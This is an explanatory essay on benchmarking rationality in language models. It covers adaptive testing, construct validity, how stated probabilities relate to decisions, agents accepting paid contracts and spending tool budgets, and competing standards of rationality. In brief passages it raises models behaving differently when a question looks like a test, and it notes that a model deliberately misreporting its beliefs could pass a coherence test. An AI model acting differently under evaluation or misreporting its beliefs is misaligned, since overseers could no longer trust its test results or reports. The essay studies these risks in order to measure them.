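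Adaptive testing re-estimates a model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative item left. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* on six models at successive stages of training. Using a fiftieth of the items on the MMLU knowledge test, it gave more stable results than random selection and better predicted results on a related test. The team also found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. The same check might expose flawed keys in a rationality benchmark. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reduces the number of items further by stopping as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

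Models that take an adaptive test can be compared only by their estimated abilities, not by their share of correct answers, because strong and weak models both end up with items they get right about half the time. The selection of items can also become lopsided. If medical items were the most informative for one model, its rationality test could become a test of medical decisions unless the makers set a quota for each domain and element. If every remaining item is too easy for a model, the test needs new ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a procedure that searches for items near the limit of the model's ability.

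### Harder arithmetic or a harder decision?

The fifth stage of the ice cream problem takes the most strategic reasoning but hardly any arithmetic, only comparing numbers in a table. The second stage is a simpler decision that takes more calculation. If a model fails the second stage but passes the fifth, the levels may still be in the right order, because the model may just be bad at multiplying.

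To separate the two, one can vary them independently:

| | Earnings given | Earnings to be calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of place | the beach averages $50 and the fair pays $45 | the beach pays $100 with a probability of 50%, and the fair pays $45 |
| Price game | the table of earnings above | the number of customers at each pair of prices, to be multiplied by your price |

For example, if you charge $3 and the rival charges $4, the last version states that you get 80 customers, and the model has to calculate that you earn $240. The correct decision is the same in both columns.

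Suppose a model scores 98% and 90% in the first row and 70% and 45% in the second. In the first column, which needs no calculation, the game alone lowers the score by 28 points. Calculation lowers it by 8 points in the first row and 25 in the second. The second drop is larger partly because the price game takes nine multiplications instead of one. A benchmark with only the top left and bottom right versions would show a drop of 53 points, and readers could not tell whether the game or the calculation caused it.

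Arithmetic skill can account for much of a model's score when it answers without written reasoning. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, scored the set-up of a problem separately from its calculation. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, calculation limited performance far more than set-up did, and writing out the steps mainly improved calculation. In STEER-ME, skill with exponents similarly explained part of the performance gap between questions with and without exponents.

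One could also rate each item separately on each kind of demand it makes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this with automated rubrics whose ratings people have checked. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the rated collection contains 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, each rated on 18 scales that run from 0 to above 5. In the ice cream problem, the second stage would rate higher on quantitative reasoning, while the fifth would rate higher on understanding other minds.

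Economists have a similar dispute about people. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared how people value lotteries with how they value riskless copies of them. For example, the copy of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. People made similar errors with both, which suggests that much of their apparent attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of the calculation. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* objects that the similarity came from the 75% of participants who made mistakes on comprehension questions. Oprea replies that even among participants who made no mistakes on those questions, people who misjudged the copies more also misjudged the lotteries more.

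Riskless copies would be an easy control for language models too. A model that values both the lottery and its riskless copy at $2 has probably miscalculated, while one that values only the lottery at $2 may be averse to risk.

### Ceilings in 2026

Difficulty levels that separated the models of 2024 may be too easy to separate current ones. With discrimination a = 1, two models with abilities of 4 and 5 would score 98.2% and 99.3% on items of difficulty 0, a gap that is easy to miss. On items of difficulty 4.5, they would score 38% and 62%.

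Some economic tests barely distinguish between models. In the St. Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads, and the prize usually starts at $2 and doubles with every extra toss. The average prize is infinite, but few people would pay much to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) capped the game at 20 tosses, and 26 of 28 models priced it at its average payout. With a risk-neutral answer key, all 26 would get this item right. Similarly, all twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested had perfect scores for monotonicity and continuity.

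The generated betting games provide the clearest evidence from game theory. Shadarevian and colleagues computed the equilibrium for 27 of their 50 games and had ten models play against it. The five frontier models broke even, the best possible result, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal move in 99.1% of its decisions, and did almost as well in the hardest third of the games it could be scored on. For the frontier models as a group, the share of optimal moves fell from 98% in the easiest third to 93% in the hardest.

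These models still have room to improve against weaker opponents, where equilibrium play does not win as much as possible. Models played against fixed programs and received scores from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored about 1 when it could read the program's strategy and 0.81 when it could not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from about 1 to 0.71.

A test that is too easy for a model can also become hard when its wording changes. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studies auctions where the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder. Claude Sonnet 5 bid that amount until the researchers restated the rules as a menu of prices. It then missed by about $8.70 on average, often because it applied the formula for another kind of auction. The change did not affect GPT-5's bids.

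Some models appear to reach a benchmark's ceiling only because of scoring errors. According to *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, reasoning models often used up their word limit before they answered, and the scoring program then filled in the equilibrium bid. This happened for 89% of Kimi K2 Thinking's auction results, so the bids alone looked like nearly perfect play.

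The right answer is more difficult to compute at harder levels. Most of the 23 betting games without a computed equilibrium are too large to solve on one machine, and they include most of the games on which the models differ most. Matches between models can show which one wins more chips in these games, but not how far the winner is from perfect play.

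## Whether the scores measure rationality

A benchmark can have correct answer keys and well-chosen difficulty levels and still measure the wrong thing. A model that does well on sunk-cost items may be good at ignoring money already spent, or it may only be good at subtraction. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence, which they cannot check against a direct measurement. Instead, they look for several kinds of evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after.

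| Question | Psychologists' term | What would support a sunk-cost test for models |
|---|---|---|
| Do the items cover the concept? | content validity | it includes projects worth finishing as well as projects worth abandoning |
| Do tests of the same component agree? | convergent validity | models that do well on it also do well on other sunk-cost tests |
| Can another ability explain the scores? | discriminant validity | it ranks models differently from an arithmetic test |
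| Do the scores predict decisions elsewhere? | predictive validity | models that do well on it also give up failing plans when they work as agents |

### How often benchmark makers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that many benchmark papers offer little of this evidence. They screened 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark for language models.

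| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| defines the quality it sets out to measure | 78% |
| gives evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| compares the benchmark with others of its kind | 35% |
| compares models with people | 32% |
| uses error margins or statistical tests to compare results | 16% |
| uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 53% is a lenient count, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design reflected users' needs better. The figures are also approximate. When two reviewers examined the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

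Nearly half of the definitions were of qualities whose meaning is disputed, and rationality is one of these. For such qualities, Bean and colleagues recommend a precise definition and a separate score for each part, and STEER has both. They also recommend separately testing any unrelated skill that the tasks require, as STEER-ME does for exponents.

### What the items leave out

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites a definition of a rational agent as one that bases its decisions on information about the world, is logically consistent, ignores irrelevant context, and can rank its options. Most rationality benchmarks concentrate on the last three. A typical item lists the options, the payoffs, and often the probabilities. The owner of a half-built factory, by contrast, has to find out what finishing it would cost, think of alternatives such as selling it,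 and notice when an important fact is missing.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether models can notice a missing fact. In one of their items, a student has failed every course so far, and the model has to decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Offering support is the better choice if the probability of dropping out is at least

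100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%

Another version replaces the cost of unnecessary support with a sentence about how long the support takes. Without the cost, no decision is justified, so the model should identify what is missing instead of choosing.

The team trained six small models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, to recognize what information was missing. The models learned to do so, but then made worse decisions when nothing was missing. For five of the six, the best results came from using two specialized models, one to check the information and the other to make the decision. Most rationality benchmarks could not detect a failure to notice missing information, because every item has a right option. The closest equivalent to an option for missing information is "No other option is correct" in STEER-ME.

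### Is rationality one trait in people?

An overall rationality score makes most sense if its components are correlated, so that someone who ignores sunk costs also tends to judge probabilities well. Psychologists have studied for decades whether this is true of people, and whether rationality is distinct from intelligence.

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which has 20 subtests. Some test reasoning about probability and scientific evidence, some test the ability to resist an easy but wrong first answer, and others measure unfounded beliefs such as superstitions. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak argue that rationality is broader than intelligence. Intelligence helps people do well on such tests, but so do habits of thought, such as a willingness to consider evidence against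 one's own view.

The full test is long, and *Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter about it, describes a short form with 11 of the subtests, which most people finish in less than two hours, and a study of 372 people who took it. *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017), a reader's summary of the researchers' book, gives some of the correlations. The short form correlates at 0.97 with the full test, partly because the full test contains it. An even shorter version, with only the questions on probability and scientific reasoning, gives a more informative result. It correlates at 0.79 with the remaining subtests, so people who reason well about probabilities and experiments also tend to do well on the rest.

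The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery is narrower and more like the benchmarks for language models. It covers skills such as resisting framing effects, ignoring sunk costs and applying a stated decision rule. According to the same summary, the CART's developers argue that this battery depends heavily on thinking processes, whereas the CART also covers knowledge.

In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021), Burgoyne, Hambrick and Engle found a strong but far from perfect link between the two. They gave 331 people several tests of each and estimated what the tests of each kind have in common. The two common factors correlated at 0.54, so they share about 29% of their variation (0.54² ≈ 0.29). This method removes much of the random error in the individual tests, so such error does not explain why the correlation is below 1. But only some of the rationality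 tests reflected a common ability, which is a reason to be careful with a single overall score.

Other researchers describe a weaker link. According to *“Dysrationalia” Among University Students*, correlations between rationality and intelligence are generally low or absent. Unreliable tests may account for part of the disagreement, because random error in either test lowers the correlation between them:

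observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error. If the true correlation between rationality and intelligence is 0.54, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for a handful of rationality puzzles and 0.8 for an intelligence test, the observed correlation will be only about 0.31. *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a post on the forum of an intelligence-test website, describes a twin study that found a closer link, with rationality either part of general intelligence or the same thing.

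The best argument for treating rationality as more than a by-product of intelligence is that rationality scores predict what people do. *“Dysrationalia” Among University Students* links low scores to doctors choosing worse treatments, parents failing to vaccinate their children, and people wasting money on dubious remedies.

### Rationality or general ability in models

General ability is harder to rule out as an explanation for models' scores than for people's, because models differ in ability far more than most people do. If a sample ranges from a model that can barely follow instructions to one that can prove theorems, almost any two tests will rank the models similarly.

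For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Some test abilities, such as reasoning or knowledge, and the others test aspects of safety, such as bias. If these labels are meaningful, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. A single estimate of each model's ability predicted its answers to reasoning and knowledge questions about as well as two separate estimates did.

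Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of unsafe requests, the team also found that a shared format (multiple choice, free answers that a program matches to a key, or free answers that a model judges) predicted similar rankings better than a shared label did. The coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label.

One of the bias benchmarks resembles a reasoning test. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that it can't be determined. A model that picks John may be biased, but it may also have failed to detect that the text doesn't give the answer. The social questions in CogBias have the same form and the same weakness.

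None of the 56 benchmarks is labeled a test of rationality, but the method would work for such tests. A researcher would test the same models on two biases, such as sunk costs and framing, and measure each bias twice, once with an answer key and once with paired items. The two sunk-cost scores should agree with each other more than either agrees with the framing score in the same format. Comparing results from different papers can't replace this test. Malberg and colleagues found strong framing effects in 2024, and others have since found weak ones, but they tested different models.

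One can also remove the influence of general ability with a partial correlation. If A and B are two rationality scores and G is a score for general ability, it is

r(A, B without G) = (r(AB) − r(AG) × r(BG)) / √((1 − r(AG)²) × (1 − r(BG)²))

Suppose that scores for sunk costs and the certainty effect correlate at 0.6, and that each correlates at 0.7 with a mathematics test. Controlling for the mathematics test, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51 ≈ 0.22, so most of the apparent connection came from whatever that test measures. But with only 20 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.26 to 0.61, and it would be even wider if several models came from the same family. A convincing analysis needs many more models than most rationality benchmarks have tested.

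The evidence so far suggests that general ability explains some scores much better than others. In *Rationality Check!*, the accuracy of groups of models on exam questions was closely correlated with their cognitive science scores, and in STEER-ME, skill with exponents explained much of one performance gap. But more capable models were not clearly less biased in Malberg and colleagues' paired tests, and GPT-5.4-Mini chose more coherently than the full GPT-5.4 in the ladder test.

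Removing all influence of mathematical skill from the scores would also be a mistake. Someone who cannot compare 0.5 × $100 with $45 will make worse decisions about money, so arithmetic belongs in a score meant to predict how well a model will decide. It is a distraction if the score is meant to show that the model weighs outcomes sensibly once it has the numbers.

### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

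A model may estimate that a patient has a 5% chance of heart disease and still treat the patient as ill. An earlier paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), tested four model versions on medical cases. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it received the same facts and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

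The main test requires no assumption about how bad a missed diagnosis is. If a model gives a group of patients a 30% probability of having a condition, and that number reflects all its information about their illness, the patients it diagnoses should be as likely to have the condition as the others in the group. If 50% of the patients it diagnoses have the condition and only 20% of the others do, its decisions use information that the 30% left out.

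Such extra information appeared in all 16 combinations of model and medical condition, but it was small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5–6% for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. The models also mostly became more willing to diagnose as their stated probability rose. The only clear exception was Llama on children with fever.

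A model can fail this test even if it has a settled opinion. If it treats the risk as 30% but reports 25% on one occasion and 35% on another, its decision adds information about that opinion beyond what it reported. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this by treating every answer as a noisy sign of one underlying belief. They asked several models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They estimated the belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

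For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. A single stated probability was over 90% as useful for ranking cases as all the other answers together. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The same experiment described one decision in three ways: as a threshold ("act if the probability is above 33%"), as a pair of penalties in which missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or as a bet that wins two points or loses one. A chooser who maximizes average points should act in the same cases under all three descriptions. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was described as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest model. These results support using a strong model's stated probabilities to interpret its decisions. They also fit the suspicion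 that coherence largely follows general ability.

In the experiment with the student who might drop out, Yamin and colleagues found that untrained small models acted against their own stated probabilities and changed those probabilities when shown the costs. Training reduced both problems, and much of the improvement carried over to new subject areas and new descriptions of the costs. The training examples used each model's own earlier estimate as the correct probability, rather than the true outcome, so a model could become perfectly coherent and still be wrong about which students drop out.

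Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' medical probabilities were consistent with each other. If half of the patients have high blood pressure, and the risk is 40% with it and 10% without it, the overall risk must be 25%. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one, although both kinds of test are supposed to measure coherence.

### Accepting work for pay

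Most benchmark items state the probabilities, but an agent usually has to estimate them. One of the most important is its chance of succeeding at a task it is about to try. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for a failure. The model estimated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result if it had accepted.

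The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. All the models overestimated their chances of success, even on the ninth contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about zero.

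Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. They found that each model accepted a contract fairly consistently when its estimate was above some threshold. From the thresholds, they worked out how much the model valued money. At the threshold p, a model with w dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

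Suppose a model with no money accepts a one-dollar bet only when its chance of winning is above 60%. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) must be −1.5, so losing a dollar counts for one and a half times as much as gaining one. All the models were cautious in this sense.

This is weaker evidence of rationality than it seems. Each model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same answer, so it could easily make the two match. Every fitted utility function rises with money, which the researchers count as a sign of rationality, but their equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0% and 100% because it forces the gain from an extra dollar and the loss from a missing one to have the same sign. The researchers also instructed the models to decline any contract on which they were not confident, which may explain the models' caution.

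The finding about overconfidence doesn't depend on any of this. A model that puts its chance of success at 80% when it is really 50% would predict an average profit of 60 cents per contract when the true average is zero. It could still get every expected-value item in STEER right.

The models had to answer without reasoning in this experiment, because they could otherwise have solved the task before estimating their chances. In another experiment with longer software tasks, reasoning models were no better at predicting their own success. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

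### Spending a budget

An agent also has to decide how much to spend on finding an answer. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 304 tasks with a budget and a price list. Searching local documents costs 18 units, reading one costs 22, a broader web search costs 70, and a deep research tool costs 260. Some tasks need only the cheap search, while others require the deep research tool.

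An average over all the tasks would reward an agent that always makes the same choice. A simple program that always bought deep research, and received the answer each time, succeeded on 76% of tasks overall but on only 12% of those in which the agent should save money. The team therefore calculates one success rate for the groups of tasks that often call for a costly option and another for the groups that call for saving, and also reports the lower of the two.

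The three language-model agents that worked with these prices did badly, with overall success rates of 24.0% for Claude Sonnet, 17.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.9% for GPT-5.4. None scored above 7.3% on the stricter measure. Larger budgets did not lead to better choices. On the 115 tasks that required deep research, the full route to an answer cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never bought the research with a budget of 202 units, which was too small for the full route, but with 644 units it still bought it in only 3 of the 115 tasks. Gemini instead bought research it did not need. On tasks that a cheap search could solve, it bought deep research 1% of the time with the smallest budget and 19% of the time with the largest.

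It is not clear how much of this is poor economic judgment. GPT-5.4 used no tools in most of its attempts at the 115 tasks, so it may not have compared prices. The success rate also treats a right answer as worth any amount within the budget, but an agent that valued the answer at 300 units would be right not to spend 322. Four coding agents had much higher success rates, up to 65.1% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. However, their recorded costs were based on running time and changed files instead of the prices they saw, so their results don't show how economically they solved the tasks.

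Neither the contracts nor the budget tasks show whether a benchmark score predicts such behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of test. They could then check whether a sunk-cost or expected-value score predicts an agent's profits better than a general knowledge score does.

### When a question looks like a test

A model may give the textbook answer when it recognizes an exercise and behave differently when the same decision comes up in its work. STEER-ME provides weak evidence of this. Models applied theorems about efficient markets less accurately to technology than to the consumer goods common in economics exercises. But real technology markets are often less competitive, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of recognizing an exercise.

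A better experiment would present the same decision in two settings. One would be an ordinary sunk-cost question about a company's failing software. In the other, an agent managing the company's contracts would come across the same figures in its files and have to renew or cancel the software contract. An added line in half of the agent's files could identify the task as an evaluation, to separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of having to find the figures.

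Imaginary money raises a related problem. People in economics experiments can keep the money they win, but a model may treat the stakes as fictional, as Qwen3-8B did when it reasoned that an AI cannot receive money. Yamin and colleagues avoid assuming that a model wants a particular reward, partly because it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. The contracts in Barkan and colleagues' study share this weakness because nobody paid the models, although the instructions told them to maximize profit.

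### Disagreements about the standard

Even if a score predicted a model's decisions perfectly, people could disagree about which decisions are rational. Defenders of expected utility point out that someone who violates its conditions can end up worse off by their own standards, as with the money pump. Critics reply that some violations are reasonable responses to a lack of knowledge.

#### Unknown odds

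The clearest case is ambiguity aversion. In *Sparks of Rationality*, most models showed it when they chose between an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and a second urn with 50 balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they name as the winner. No single estimate can justify this, because they would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the second urn.

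In the 1960s, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed solving this problem by tossing a coin to decide which colour to name. You would then name each colour half of the time. If the second urn has 40 red balls and 10 black ones, you will win 80% of your bets on red and 20% of your bets on black, which makes 50% overall. The same is true of any other mixture, so the second urn is as good as the first.

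People who consider ambiguity aversion reasonable can answer that, once the coin has landed, you again hold a bet with unknown odds. They may also reject the demand for a single estimate. If you know only that the urn has between 15 and 35 red balls, you might judge each bet by its worst case, which is 30% for either colour. The same reasoning could lead a doctor to prefer a treatment that worked for 6,000 of 10,000 patients to one that worked for 3 of 5. Under expected utility theory, the two are equally good for a single patient if the doctor puts both chances of success at 60%. If there will be many more patients, the less-tested treatment may be better by the same theory, because trying it would provide useful information.

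Benchmark designers can respond by widening the standard. The medical tests of Yamin and colleagues allow for choosers who are partly random, and for some who guard against the worst case when they are unsure what an outcome is worth. Under a wider standard, passing is weaker evidence of rationality. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass. Andrews keeps the stricter standard for the joint test of beliefs and preferences.

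#### Rules that suit their surroundings

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a more basic objection. He argues that one should judge a way of deciding by how well it works in the environment where people use it, not by whether it satisfies a set of axioms. He calls this ecological rationality.

An investor choosing among ten funds could estimate the return and risk of each and calculate the best mixture, or put a tenth of the money in each. With only a few years of data, the estimates may be so unreliable that the simple rule earns more. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions state the expected return and risk exactly, which removes the uncertainty that makes the simple rule attractive.

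Gigerenzer's approach also casts doubt on framing tests. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive, rather than that 10% die, may be hinting at a recommendation, and a patient can reasonably act on it. In a benchmark, a program chooses the wording at random, so the wording implies no recommendation. But the prompt does not always make this clear, and responding to such hints may help a model's users outside the benchmark. Smolin and Wilder decline to call framing effects irrational for a similar reason. A model that is less likely to act when the decision is a bet may just be averse to risk.

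By Gigerenzer's standard, profit from the programming contracts is a better measure of rationality than fit with a utility function. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became choosier about contracts without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve. This worked well in a test where half of the contracts would have lost money, but it would cost the model money if nearly all the tasks were easy. The score therefore applies only to environments like the one in the test.

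#### Whose beliefs?

Applying theories of rational choice to a language model also requires deciding what counts as one chooser. On one philosophical view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. The strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested do fairly well by this standard. But the beliefs might belong to the model as a whole, to a single conversation, or to a character that the model is playing.

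In one experiment, two models each reasoned about the same case five times and gave a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Separate conversations with one model can therefore reach different opinions from the same facts. Two doctors can also disagree in this way without being irrational, and the same is true of the model if each conversation counts as a separate decision-maker.

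Andrews's advice to keep one role throughout a test deals with part of this problem, but a model can still make different decisions in two conversations with the same role. Whether that should lower its score depends on how the model is used. Someone who wants several independent opinions may welcome the variety, but a bank that opens a new conversation for every loan application will want the same decision for two applicants with the same finances.
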